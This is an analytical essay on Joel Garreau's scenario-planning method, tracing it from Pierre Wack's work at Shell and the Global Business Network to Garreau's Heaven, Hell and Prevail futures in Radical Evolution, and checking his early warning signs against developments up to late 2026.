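# Joel Garreau's scenario method and its roots in the Global Business Network

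## What was the Global Business Network, and what did Garreau learn there?

Scenario planning is the practice of building several stories of the future and testing present decisions against all of them. Each story, or scenario, is a plausible and internally consistent account of what might happen, not a prediction. The Global Business Network (GBN), a Californian consultancy, taught the practice to companies and governments from the late 1980s until 2013.

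Joel Garreau, for many years a reporter and editor at The Washington Post, belonged to the Global Business Network (GBN). He had made his name with two books about how Americans live and settle, *The Nine Nations of North America* (1981) and *Edge City* (1991). In *Radical Evolution* (2005), he applied GBN's scenario method to technologies that change human beings. The website of The Garreau Group, his network of sources, calls him a "long-time member" of GBN, and his Arizona State University faculty profile says he worked at GBN as a scenario planner.

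### From forecasts to scenarios

The scenario method came out of the Cold War. Herman Kahn, a futurist and game theorist who consulted for the RAND Corporation, introduced it to the American military in the 1950s, according to the business school IMD. Pierre Wack, an economist at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, contributed most to the corporate version. Harvard Business Review (2013) describes him as a former magazine editor with a leaning towards Eastern philosophy and mysticism. Wack and his colleagues at Shell's French company knew Kahn's work and wondered whether it would help them plan in the oil business.

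They criticized forecasting. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) conceded that forecasts are quite often right, but thought this made them dangerous. Forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow will look like today, so they do well in calm years, earn trust, and then fail at the turning points, when a company most needs the warning. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American economists was that the country's output would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982. It shrank by 1.8 per cent. Wack did not believe that hiring better forecasters would solve the problem.

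From 1965, Shell used a company-wide system to plan six years ahead, on the assumption that the oil business would keep growing as before. Scenario planners call this an "official future", meaning one that an organisation assumes without examining it.

Wack's first attempt at an alternative did not work. Around 1970, the planners at Shell Française built four scenarios from two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The scenarios led to obvious, conflicting strategies and gave managers no way to choose among them. But while studying these questions, the planners noticed that some of the outcomes they had thought uncertain were already determined. Wack used the monsoon as an example. If heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, the flood will predictably reach Rishikesh within about two days and Benares some days later.

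He called such things predetermined elements, events that planners can treat as bound to happen because their causes are already in place. The remaining open questions are the critical uncertainties, and their answers decide which scenario comes about. Most of the skill lies in telling the two apart, because a planner who confuses them will write four scenarios about the wrong question.

### A consultancy built from a guest list

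Peter Schwartz ran Shell's scenario planning from 1982 to 1986, well after the oil shocks that made its reputation. He then founded GBN with the Shell planner Napier Collyns, the philosopher Jay Ogilvy, the media executive Lawrence Wilkinson and Stewart Brand, who had created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a handbook of the 1960s counterculture. Some sources date the founding to 1987, but *Peter Schwartz*, a profile on the website of The Long Now Foundation, where Schwartz sat on the board, gives 1988.

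Clients paid for the people they would meet as much as for the scenario technique. In 1998 The Economist counted nearly a hundred clients, from IBM to the government of Singapore, each paying $35,000 a year for workshops, a private website, a book club and access to GBN's network of outside experts. Custom scenario projects cost extra. The Irish Times' *What is GBN?* lists among the members the musician Brian Eno, the novelists William Gibson and Bruce Sterling, the sociologist Sherry Turkle and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. In Sinica's *The Art of the Plausible*, a technology journalist whom GBN invited in the mid-2000s, when he was working in Beijing, remembers being struck by how badly the name "business network" fitted the people.

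The odd mixture of people had a purpose beyond glamour. Executives in one industry tend to share an official future that an anthropologist or a science-fiction writer probably does not.

### The procedure, step by step

Schwartz set out the method in *The Art of the Long View* (1991), which Mind Tools, a management-training site, condenses into eight steps. The steps are easier to follow with an invented example, a small company that runs the only car ferry to an island and has to replace its ageing ship.

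The work starts from a specific decision. Here the board must order either one large ferry, built to last thirty years, or two small ones. The board's official future is that traffic will grow by two per cent a year, as it always has.

Next the planners list the local factors that would make the decision a success or a failure: the numbers of year-round residents and summer visitors, fares, and the cost of crews. Then they look for the driving forces behind these factors, which are larger changes in society, technology, economics, politics and the environment. For the ferry, these might be mainland house prices, remote work, fuel regulation and the national transport budget.

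The planners then sort the list. Some items are predetermined. The old hull will fail its inspection within five years, and half of the islanders are already over sixty, so trips to the mainland hospital will increase. These facts go into every scenario. The planners rank the remaining items by importance and uncertainty, and look for the two that score highest on both. Suppose they choose whether the state will build a bridge and whether the year-round population will grow or shrink. Each becomes an axis, and crossing the two axes produces four scenarios, one for each combination of outcomes.

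| | The state builds a bridge | No bridge |
|---|---|---|
| **Population grows** | *Suburb*: commuters drive to work and the ferry loses its trade | *Full Deck*: newcomers fill every sailing, winter included |
| **Population shrinks** | *Day Trip*: visitors come by car and leave by evening | *Last Boat*: a few elderly residents depend on a service that loses money |

The planners now write up each box as a narrative with causes and a sequence of events, because a label alone isn't persuasive. Then they rehearse the decision in each world. The large ferry pays for itself only in *Full Deck*. Two small ferries would be a little cramped in *Full Deck*, but the company could sell one in *Last Boat*, and small ships are easier to sell in the bridge worlds. The board might order one small ferry now and take an option on a second.

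Last, the group chooses early warning signs, which are observable events that suggest a particular scenario is beginning. Test borings in the strait would point to a bridge, and enrolment in the first class of the island school would show whether the population was growing or shrinking. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a later adaptation for workshops, also asks participants to discuss which scenario they find most probable and which they would like to be true, which is a good way to notice when people are confusing the two.

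The grid has the same shape as the one Wack had found useless in France. GBN in effect addressed that problem by having the group sort the driving forces first. If the group has examined those forces carefully, the two axes may be questions the board had never asked. Otherwise, the procedure will still produce four stories with catchy names, and none of the later steps will expose the mistake. Ogilvy and Schwartz also taught other methods, such as starting from the official future and asking what could disrupt it, but GBN became known for the two-by-two grid.

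GBN also applied the method to the pace of technological change. The Independent reported that Schwartz presented four scenarios at GBN's first meeting in London. In two of them, a burst of progress was followed by a pause while the new systems became established. GBN still considered it an open question whether the acceleration would continue.

### "Conspiracy of Heretics"

The best evidence of what Garreau learned from GBN is "Conspiracy of Heretics", his November 1994 article for Wired. In this mix of reporting and memoir, he describes how GBN drew him in and explains why forecasting fails and what the network did instead.

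Garreau is open about his conflict of interest. He was a GBN member writing about GBN for a magazine whose editor, Kevin Kelly, was also a member. Such overlap was common in that circle. Whole Earth Redux's *Access to Cool* describes an earlier case, in which a report on the world's teenagers acknowledged in its introduction that GBN had provided the $5,500 travel budget. GBN's clients were to get the fuller research. Even with the disclosure, Garreau's article is an insider's account, and its success stories need checking against other sources.

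Two of GBN's ideas matter for Garreau's later work. The first is that GBN valued "remarkable people", its term for the outsiders it consulted. The roster in the article includes Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, and Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. Eleven years later, in *Radical Evolution*, Garreau made Joy the spokesman for Hell and Lanier the spokesman for Prevail, two of the book's three futures. The second idea is that people find success harder to imagine than disaster. A believable account of things going well has to explain how, and Garreau thought that planners had to work at it deliberately.

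### What happened at Shell

Garreau repeats the founding legend of scenario planning, that scenarios prepared Shell for the 1973 oil shock. According to Shell's own history of its scenarios (Shell, 2013), the planners had dared management to imagine an oil crisis, and the company's decision makers were mentally ready when the Arab embargo followed the Yom Kippur War that October.

In Wack's much messier account, Shell's first full set of scenarios gave top managers nothing they could act on. The planners then stopped varying numbers and studied the oil producers one at a time, asking what each would want. Iran's reserves would soon start to fall, so it would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend the income. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the money, so none had a motive to pump as much as the industry's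 forecasts required.

In September 1972 Wack's team presented six scenarios in two families. The A-family scenarios involved a disruption of the oil supply. The B-family scenarios assumed there would be enough oil, to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect this. One of them, nicknamed the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge finds in every oil province at once, producers content to drain their reserves and bank the proceeds, and no war or accident while there was no spare capacity.

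Top management was impressed, but Wack found that over the following months "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. The A-family scenarios had also placed the disruption in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate their price agreement, two years later than it happened. The planners rebuilt the set in 1973 to fit managers' actual worries more closely, and Wack thought that this version worked. He also remarked that the events of October convinced anyone who still doubted, so some of the persuasion credited to the scenarios in the legend was due to the embargo.

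By 1973 Wack's team had classed the price rise as predetermined and dropped the B-family of scenarios. The only alternatives they kept were two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. This was very nearly a prediction of one particular future, with only the date and the size left open. Scenario planning's most famous success at Shell came from analysts who worked out what the producers would do, said so, and used scenarios to make their colleagues listen, even though, according to Harvard Business Review, scenario planning there was never really about predicting the future.

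Shell's planners were not the only people to foresee the crisis. Madureira, in a study of forecasts made before it, credits three men with guessing what was coming: Wack, his colleague Ted Newland, and James Akins, an oil specialist at the US State Department. Akins reached his view outside Shell's planning group, but Shell had been briefing governments, so their views may not have been entirely independent.

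*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a historical study that draws on the scenario archives at Oxford, treats the scenarios as tools of influence as well as foresight, meant to persuade Western governments and publics that the world still needed the big oil companies. It places Wack's articles within a literature of "considerable hyperbole" and says Schwartz carried the mythmaking on to GBN. Wack remains the best witness to what happened inside the company, but he was describing his own work twelve years later in a journal for managers.

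### Mont Fleur

The second story concerns South Africa. In 1991, with Nelson Mandela free and the negotiations to end apartheid under way, a group of South Africans invited Adam Kahane, then at Shell in London, to lead a scenario exercise at the Mont Fleur conference centre outside Cape Town. Reos Partners' *Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2005), from the consultancy where Kahane later worked, puts the team at 22 politicians, activists, academics and businessmen from across the political spectrum. They agreed on four stories for the decade to 2002:

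- *Ostrich*: the white government avoids a negotiated settlement.
- *Lame Duck*: a settlement comes, but the new government is too hemmed in to act.
- *Icarus*: a popular black government spends beyond its means and crashes the economy.
- *Flight of the Flamingos*: the country takes off slowly, and everyone rises together.

A national newspaper carried the fourteen-page report as an insert, and the team took the stories to more than fifty groups.

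The *Icarus* scenario caused the most disagreement. Kahane (2010) recalls in *Learning from Experience* that Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, the leading economists of the African National Congress (ANC), presented it to leaders who expected to redistribute the country's wealth quickly. Some objected, but Joe Slovo, who chaired the Communist Party, told them to take it seriously because he had seen socialist programmes fail in the Soviet Union. After 1994 the ANC governed with strict fiscal discipline, and Kahane concludes that Mont Fleur helped to avert an economic disaster.

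His own evidence supports a weaker claim. The passage in which Mandela says "I got frightened" describes a briefing on the economy, which the white government's finance minister gave to Manuel and Manuel repeated to Mandela. The minister had offered it one evening at a Mont Fleur workshop, so the exercise provided the contact, but what frightened Mandela was an ordinary economic briefing. Looking back in 2000, Manuel could still recite the scenarios, but he said the path from Mont Fleur to the government's economic programme was "not a straight line". Mont Fleur also had competition. Reos Partners mention dozens of similar forums in those years, and Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* points to earlier and parallel scenario projects, among them the "High Road" and "Low Road" that Clem Sunter of the mining company Anglo American had made famous in the 1980s. It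 seems well supported that Mont Fleur gave the ANC's economists a memorable word for a danger they already feared, but nobody can say how much policy would have differed without it.

Mont Fleur also changed the purpose of the exercise. Shell's planners wrote about a world that the company could not control and had to adapt to. The South Africans wrote three futures to avoid and one to work towards, and they were among the people who would decide which came about. Kahane himself distinguishes scenarios written to study the future from those written to shape it. Garreau's Prevail scenario, in which people take charge of the outcome, is of the second kind.

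### Mexico, and the end of the firm

Schwartz disliked hearing scenarios called predictions, but he still claimed successes for them. He told Time for *Forecasting*, an October 2004 profile, that GBN had very rarely missed, and that every set of scenarios included the real future if the team had done its homework. *Forecasting* credited him with a 1980s scenario, "the Greening of Russia", that foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's rise. Schwartz had paired it with "the New Stalinism", about a hard-line backlash, which would have looked prescient if the hardliners had won. A varied enough set will nearly always contain a scenario that looks prescient afterwards, so such successes are weak evidence for the method.

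Failures are more informative than successes. In 1994 GBN convened a round table on Mexico, and the experts there were all optimistic. According to Taylor's *Forecasting*, they produced three scenarios, called Good, Better and Best. Three weeks later the peso collapsed. Garreau's article had come out that November, at almost the same time. The method is supposed to protect a group from its own official future, but all three scenarios were versions of that future. The case is also evidence against Garreau's belief that success is harder to imagine than failure. The Mexico panel imagined success easily, apparently because everyone in the room already expected it.

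In 2000 the founders sold GBN to the Monitor Group, a strategy consultancy in Massachusetts, for a seven-figure sum. The paid membership soon ended, and the firm concentrated on scenario projects and training. Schwartz told Time that requests for these rose by a quarter in 2004. Consulting Magazine's *Michael Canning and Bansi Nagji Deloitte adds Monitor to the mix* (2013) reported that Monitor filed for bankruptcy in November 2012 and agreed to sell its assets to the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte for $116 million. About 800 employees moved to Deloitte. GBN ceased to operate when the sale closed in January 2013.

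## How did Garreau apply the method in Radical Evolution?

In the late 1990s, the web, mobile phones and cheap microprocessors were spreading through American life, and people argued about whether this was the biggest thing since the printing press or since fire. Garreau, then at The Washington Post, could not find the effects in the news. He recalls in *The Future of Human Nature*, the prologue to *Radical Evolution*, that the headlines involved little except "peace, prosperity and Monica", the last a reference to President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky.

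This puzzled Garreau because earlier technologies had rearranged society. In agrarian societies, families ran most enterprises, even the big ones in Renaissance Venice. Then the railway and the telegraph allowed businesses to span continents. No family had enough trusted relatives to staff businesses that large, so hierarchical corporations developed instead. Marxism arose in reaction, and Garreau wondered where the new Marxists were.

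Garreau settled on the idea that culture lags behind technology. The 1950s brought television, mainframe computers and nuclear missiles, but the cultural upheaval came in the 1960s. He sees the same sequence in the 1920s and 1930s. On this reading, the quiet of the 1990s was only a delay. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on two examples, and the Great Depression explains the turmoil of the 1930s better than new technologies such as the refrigerator do. Garreau also doesn't say how long the quiet would have to last before it counted against his idea. He came to think that the coming upheaval would be about people using technology to change their own bodies and minds, and not really about computers.

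### The law-school story

The prologue includes a scenario called "The Law of Unintended Consequences", addressed to the parents of a girl in second grade. Fifteen years later, she is home for the holidays from an elite law school, and her parents ask what her classmates are like. Her classmates read books in minutes, remember everything, and go a week or more without sleep. One of them stopped a gashed knee from bleeding by concentrating on it. They share thoughts with no visible equipment, and they cock their heads while receiving information wirelessly.

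These students call themselves the Enhanced. They call the daughter a Natural, meaning someone who could have the upgrades but declines them, as a vegetarian declines meat. The Rest are people who lack the education or money to choose. The daughter is writing a paper on whether a Natural can give informed consent to a relationship with an Enhanced, or even to a date, if she cannot understand how his mind works. Her question matters because the law assumes everyone shares one human nature.

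Garreau presents the story as what the world could well be like if some of the engineering then under way worked, and says it is "not a prediction". The story challenges the parents' assumption that a clever child who works hard will be able to keep up, which in GBN's terms is an official future.

Garreau told the story again in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, apparently soon after the American election of 2008. The girl was still in second grade and law school was still fifteen years away, so the date moved from about 2020 to about 2024. No student could will a wound shut in either year. The nearest thing to the cocked head is a student consulting a chatbot on a phone, which many of the Rest can do too. Although a scenario can't fail in the way a prediction can, readers learn little about timing if the story stays fifteen years away each time he tells it.

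### The GRIN technologies and the Curve

Garreau groups the technologies behind his scenarios under the name GRIN, for genetic, robotic, information and nano. He treats the four fields as one subject because progress in each speeds up the others. In *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*, a review of the book, the religion professor Thompson (2007) picks out some of the examples. Genetic engineers might add an extra pair of chromosomes to carry plug-in modules of genes, with an off switch in case later generations wanted to undo the change. Nanotechnologists work in nanometres, or billionths of a metre, each about the length of five carbon atoms in a row. Some of them hope to build robots the size of blood cells that would patrol the body for disease.

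Garreau calls the resulting exponential change the Curve and models it on Moore's Law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the complexity of the cheapest computer chips was doubling about every year. In the popular version of the law, the power of information technology doubles every eighteen months. Bradley (2007) reports in *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century* that Garreau counts nearly thirty doublings so far. Thirty doublings would multiply the starting figure by about a billion.

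Garreau also extends the Curve back through history. He counts 4,000 years from the invention of writing to the Roman Empire, 1,800 more to the Industrial Age, 169 to the Moon landing and 20 to the Information Age. The intervals shrink, but the person making such a list chooses the milestones, and people tend to choose more from periods they know well. Bradley, a biologist, argues that objective data for the Curve exist only for information technology. Garreau seems to believe that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology follow it too.

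The prologue also passes on a rule of thumb: the last twenty years are a guide to only the next eight, and the last fifty to only the next fourteen. The figure of eight is right if the pace of change doubles every ten years. On that assumption, the change of the past *T* years will happen again within the next *x* years, where

*x* = 10 × log₂(2 − 2^(−*T*/10)).

For twenty years the formula gives 8.1, which matches Garreau's figure. For fifty years it gives 9.8, but Garreau gives fourteen. The pace would have to double only about every fifteen years to produce fourteen, so his two figures come from different curves. He attributes them to what "some claim" and "some guess".

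If the Curve keeps steepening, some futurists expect it to end in the Singularity, a point when change is so fast that everyday life stops making sense.

### The template at work

Most of *Prevail*, the book's sixth chapter, is about Jaron Lanier, including his childhood in a New Mexico border town and his envy of the cuttlefish, which communicates by animating its skin. The chapter ends with a summary organized under the headings of a scenario exercise.

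Under key elements, Garreau lists two propositions that he thinks every version of Prevail shares. People have "an uncanny history of muddling through", and they manage it because ordinary people rise to the occasion when it is the right thing to do. His example is Britain's defiance of the Third Reich. Lanier's version adds that people can shape technology's effects even if it advances exponentially, and that success is measured by the strength of the links between humans, not transistors. Garreau found an example of such links in Manila, where people used text messages to summon protesters. A local political scientist compared this to pizza delivery, with a rally at your door in thirty minutes. The protests helped to drive President Joseph Estrada from office in 2001.

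These are beliefs about people, not yet a story with the causes and sequence of events that GBN's planners would have asked for. Garreau acknowledges this when he writes that Prevail does not "assign a path" to its outcome.

Under predetermined elements, Garreau writes "Few", which is an odd entry by GBN's standards. Wack's predetermined elements were facts about the world that belonged in every scenario. Garreau's depend on whose future he is describing. The Curve is unstoppable in his Singularity scenario but might stall in Prevail.

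Garreau lists two critical uncertainties: whether exponential change will continue smoothly or suffer slowdowns, reversals and stops, and whether a smooth curve in technology would produce a smooth curve in human culture.

Garreau then adds a heading that GBN's standard procedure doesn't have, on how Prevail differs from both Heaven and Hell. In Prevail, people succeed in slowing the changes they dislike and speeding up the ones they want. He doesn't count rhetoric, protests that change little, or restrictions that merely move the work from North America to Asia.

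Last come nine early warning signs:

- Resistance to the Curve has an effect worldwide.
- The world comes to see some enhancement technologies as worth slowing or stopping, as it did with the use of nuclear weapons.
- Technologies that seemed inevitable take much longer than expected, and predictions from the early 2000s come to sound as silly as hotels on Mars.
- Researchers voluntarily stop work that they consider too dangerous.
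- Researchers turn down money for topics that they consider too dangerous.
- Researchers turn down money from organisations they object to, such as corporations and the military.
- Moore's Law runs into physical limits and stops being a reliable guide.
- Computing power no longer seems to grow exponentially, because software cannot keep up.
- Exponential change in technology has little correlation with the development of society.

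The body of the chapter deals with embedded assumptions, which Garreau regards as one of the main reasons for doing scenario work. When someone in a workshop says "Oh, that can't happen", he takes it as a sure sign of one. He thinks Heaven and Hell share the assumption that enough logic and evidence will let people project human destiny reliably. Prevail rests on the opposite assumption, that human fortunes won't follow technology's curve even if the curve is smooth. For comparison, he cites the followers of Malthus, who projected that industrial development would end in starvation, when the problem turned out to be obesity.

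### Heaven and Hell in the same format

Garreau wrote similar summaries for the other futures, and Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind*, a 2005 review by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quotes several of them. In the Singularity scenario, the Curve leads to greater-than-human intelligence before 2030. In Heaven, "almost unimaginably good things" happen more or less by themselves, including the conquest of disease and poverty and an increase in beauty, wisdom, love, truth and peace. One early warning sign of Heaven is that the phrase "The Singularity" enters common usage. An early warning sign of Hell is that "almost unimaginably bad things are happening" at an accelerating pace, destroying large parts of humanity or the biosphere.

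The Hell sign is no use as a warning, because Hell has already arrived by the time large parts of humanity are dying. Garreau's Hell chapter describes two Australian researchers who added one gene to the mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive for mice, and found that they had made the virus far deadlier. More accidents of that kind would have been a better sign, because they would come while people could still act.

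### Where Garreau left GBN's procedure

A GBN project began with a client who had a decision to make, but Garreau was writing for readers who had no decision in common. He says in the prologue that he wrote for people like his mother and his daughters, who care more about humans than about machines. He therefore had to leave out the step of rehearsing a decision, which gives the method its practical value. The remaining question is which future is arriving, which is why the early warning signs matter so much in his version.

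Garreau also arrived at his scenarios differently. Crossing his two critical uncertainties in GBN's usual grid would not have produced his three futures. Heaven and Hell would share the box where technology accelerates smoothly and society changes with it, because neither uncertainty concerns whether the change is good. Prevail would fit where technology accelerates and society changes independently of it. Technology would stall in the other two boxes, and Garreau has no separate story for either.

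He built the scenarios from interviews instead, and gave each future a leading advocate: the inventor Ray Kurzweil for Heaven, Bill Joy for Hell and Lanier for Prevail. GBN also consulted outsiders, but to challenge a group that then wrote the scenarios itself. Each of Garreau's scenarios is close to one person's worldview. This makes the futures vivid and gives readers someone to argue with, but it also makes the scenarios depend on his choice of people. Bradley points out that, with a few exceptions, Garreau's sources are not "trench workers", the laboratory scientists who know how long a modest discovery takes and how much longer it takes to get through clinical trials. He suspects that their views would have made the book less radical, and so far he has been right about the timing of the law-school story. The novelist James Cambias, in a reader's review of *Radical Evolution*, complains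 that Garreau relies on punchy quotations instead of setting out his subjects' arguments in detail.

### The warning signs in late 2026

Researchers have voluntarily stopped dangerous work, and the clearest case is mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and some biologists hoped to build a bacterium from mirror-image versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and urged that nobody make one. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Scientists met in Paris the following June to discuss where to set the limits.

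So this sign has occurred, but it is weaker evidence for Prevail than it looks. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody had to give up a working product. Biologists had also done the same thing before. In 1974 they paused some recombinant DNA experiments until they could agree on safety rules, and then resumed. Because the sign had already appeared thirty years before Garreau's book, it is little help in judging which future began after the book.

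There is global restraint on one enhancement technology, the editing of genes that children will inherit, but nothing comparable on the development of AI. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, researchers around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Most countries with a policy on heritable gene editing forbid it. For now, this restraint passes Garreau's test that the work must not simply move to another continent, though American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025.

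Moore's Law has largely stopped being a reliable guide. Around the time the book came out, engineers found that they could no longer shrink transistors and run them faster without overheating the chip. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, declared the law dead in 2022. Pat Gelsinger, then head of its rival Intel, was more supportive of the law, but in 2023 he put the doubling time at closer to three years. Although Garreau's sign of a slowdown had appeared, the computing power behind AI kept growing quickly because companies bought far more chips and ran them in parallel.

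Software has kept pace, at least in AI. Lanier's main argument against both Heaven and Hell was that it would not. He told Garreau that large programs collect so many bugs that a swarm of nanobots would crash before it could eat humanity. Kurzweil replied that the value of software doubles about every six years, and gave his own company's speech recognition as an example. In 1985 it cost $5,000 and had a vocabulary of 1,000 words. By the turn of the century it cost $50 and had a vocabulary of 100,000. The price per word had fallen ten-thousandfold in about fifteen years, halving every fourteen months or so, which is much faster than Kurzweil's general estimate for software.

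Recent evidence favours Kurzweil. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, though he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Lanier had allowed for an exception. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, he doubted that Moore's Law could outrun software's problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and programs that learn from examples may well be such an achievement. His complaint about large conventional programs still holds.

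"The Singularity" has entered common speech. Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* a few months after Garreau's book, Time put the idea on its cover in 2011, and in 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called an essay "The Gentle Singularity". The phrase's popularity is hardly evidence that disease and poverty are about to disappear, because a phrase can spread whether people expect the thing, fear it or make fun of it.

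The Hell sign has not occurred. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but the deaths did not keep accelerating.

Garreau's sign for Prevail, a lack of correlation between technology and society, is too vague to judge because he names no measure of either. The 1990s as he describes them would have shown this sign, with astounding technical change and dull headlines. In the prologue he takes this mismatch to mean that an upheaval is coming, but in the Prevail summary he takes the same kind of mismatch as a sign that people are shaping events for themselves.

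The chapter also includes a dated marker from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity. He told Garreau that if people were "still plunking around with software in 2012 or 2015", it would be a really bad sign for anyone expecting a Singularity soon. If large networks were instead learning from experience to do jobs such as coordinating air traffic, the Curve would be on track. In 2015 programmers still typed out code line by line and human controllers still directed aircraft, so the bad sign occurred. Vinge had picked a good thing to watch, but his date was early. In 2012 a neural network that had learned from about a million labelled pictures won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and by 2026 its successors were writing a good deal of the world's software. Vinge's own forecast is still open. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological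 Singularity*, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Garreau later asked in Communications of the ACM whether eBay, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which were not on his list of signs, might be early evidence of Prevail, since they let millions of people produce complex results without leaders. Many people, including Lanier, now blame some of these networks for spreading lies and setting users against each other. Lanier published *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* in 2018.

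## Why three futures, and why these three?

Garreau wrote in his prologue that "at least three" futures follow from accelerating change, so he did not think his list was complete. In Heaven, something far grander replaces humanity within two generations. In Hell, a catastrophe ends humanity within about 25 years. The third scenario, Prevail, has no date.

Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy disagree about whether the future will be good. Garreau was more interested in an assumption they share, that people can predict where humanity is headed by extending the curve of technological change. He joked that the Heaven and Hell scenarios would make summer blockbusters with much the same plot, in which revolutionary change arrives and everybody hangs on tight. Jaron Lanier rejects the assumption, so Garreau pictures the three men's thinking as a triangle and insists that Lanier's is "not some middle vision"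 between the other two.

Lanier agrees with Kurzweil that nobody is likely to stop radical evolution by wishing it away, and with Joy that the Curve could be deadly. But he expects people to shape what happens, messily and with many setbacks.

Joy fits the triangle badly. In his April 2000 Wired article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which made him the obvious spokesman for Hell, he called on researchers to give up some lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The request would be pointless if technology had already settled the outcome. Voluntary restraint by researchers is also one of Garreau's early warning signs for Prevail, so if they took Joy's advice, Garreau would have to count it as evidence for Lanier's future. Joy and Lanier both think people can choose, but they disagree about what to choose, since Lanier would not give up the chance to transcend human nature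 even if he could.

### Why society need not follow technology's curve

Lanier accepts that computer chips have improved exponentially, but he doubts that this reveals much about society. Cheaper chips don't prove that people are getting smarter. People can measure a closed system with fixed boundaries, such as the market price of a chip, but a lot of life isn't like that. The US Constitution must be remarkably sophisticated to have lasted since the days of horse-drawn transport, yet nobody has a unit for its sophistication.

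Lanier also thinks that people adapt to machines more than machines adapt to people. When Garreau praised an airline's automated telephone line, Lanier replied that it seems clever partly because callers make themselves stupider, learning which questions and words it can handle and simplifying their speech to match.

Garreau backs this up with old forecasts. In 1950 Popular Mechanics predicted that by 2000 its readers would clean the house with a hose, commute by family helicopter and eat candy made from discarded rayon underwear. Garreau sorts such failures by cause, and he thinks the most important is that inventors misunderstand human behaviour, which is why so few offices are paperless.

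This argument works better against Heaven than against Hell. Most of a technology's benefits arrive only when people adopt it, and people are slow and stubborn about doing so. A lethal virus can kill people without being widely adopted. Joy worried about technologies that one malicious person could release on everybody else, and the gap between invention and social change gives little protection against those.

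### Connection as the measure of success

Lanier considers three "ramps" along which progress could be measured. One is technological and economic, from fire to the steam engine and beyond. He rejects it because it reduces the meaning of humanity to zeros and ones. Another is moral improvement, in which people widen the circle of those they care about. He thinks this takes more energy than people have, and that anyone who is sure what goodness requires may end up forcing it on others.

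Lanier chooses connection between people as his measure of progress. He traces it from spoken language through writing, drama, printing, the telephone and the internet. Progress means that the ways people can reach each other increase in quantity, quality, variety and complexity. Lanier thinks this increase is gradual and told Garreau, "I am not saying it's accelerating". It also has no end point. Lanier borrows the idea of an infinite game from James Carse, a scholar of religion, who distinguished games people play to win from those they play to keep the game going.

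By this measure, human enhancement is fine as long as it brings people closer. Lanier would like wings that could display moving pictures from his imagination, as a cuttlefish's skin does, but he would not want to know someone who used them to show reruns of *Gilligan's Island*.

As evidence, Garreau describes a Saturday night he spent in Washington with young people who used mobile phones to "swarm", or gather at short notice wherever something was happening. He also describes students at the University of St Andrews who tracked Prince William from bar to bar by text message. These stories show that people had more contact, but not that they understood each other better, and one of the swarmers worried that flitting between events encouraged superficial relationships. Lanier says his ramp rests on "a real measurable achievement", namely whether people have understood each other, but he proposes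 no way to measure it and had also argued that nothing very complex can be measured.

### Readers look for a middle

Scenario planners distrust sets of three. In *The Art of the Long View*, Schwartz warned that people given three scenarios tend to pick one as the middle or most likely case and treat it as a forecast, which defeats the purpose of having several. Wack recommended three in the second of his 1985 articles, but he wanted one to be a surprise-free future, with its weak points marked, and the other two to present different ways of seeing the world. The danger is greatest when the scenarios differ only in degree, like GBN's Good, Better and Best for Mexico. In the Long Now Foundation's *scenario planning for the long term*, Schwartz blames that set on people "just talking to ourselves".

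Garreau's triangle should avoid this trap because his futures differ in kind. Asking what determines the outcome and whether it is good shows the difference more clearly than his own list of critical uncertainties does.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **The Curve settles it** | Heaven | Hell |
| **People settle it** | Prevail | No scenario |

Despite the triangle, two academics who reviewed the book for *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, in December 2007 still saw Prevail as a middle option. Thompson notes that Heaven and Hell are both predetermined futures, but still calls Prevail "middle-of-the-road", with Heaven too blissful, Hell too pernicious and Prevail just right. Bradley places it "somewhere between Heaven and Hell", though he also considers it optimistic overall. Two reviewers are a small sample, but both had read the whole book. The names are probably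 much of the reason, since most people given a Heaven and a Hell will look for an Earth in between.

### What could count against Prevail?

The empty box in the table, where people might have a real choice and choose badly, is a more serious problem than the reviewers' misreading. Lanier himself describes such a future when he fears "a slow suicide through nerdification", in which people give up whatever doesn't suit their computers until their lives lose all flavour. Humanity doesn't go extinct and nothing superhuman takes over, so this future is neither Hell nor Heaven, and it certainly isn't Prevail.

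Thompson wanted Garreau to add chapters called "Flounder" and "Limit". As a professor of religion, he bases this partly on human sinfulness, but his argument doesn't depend on theology, because people tend to decide in their own interest. He points out that many of Garreau's examples of enhancement came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which was not developing them for humanity in general. Garreau doesn't separate enduring from prevailing, although he opens his Prevail chapter with William Faulkner's 1950 Nobel speech, in which Faulkner said that man "will not merely endure: he will prevail". Muddling through, which Garreau treats as the essence of Prevail, sounds a lot more like enduring.

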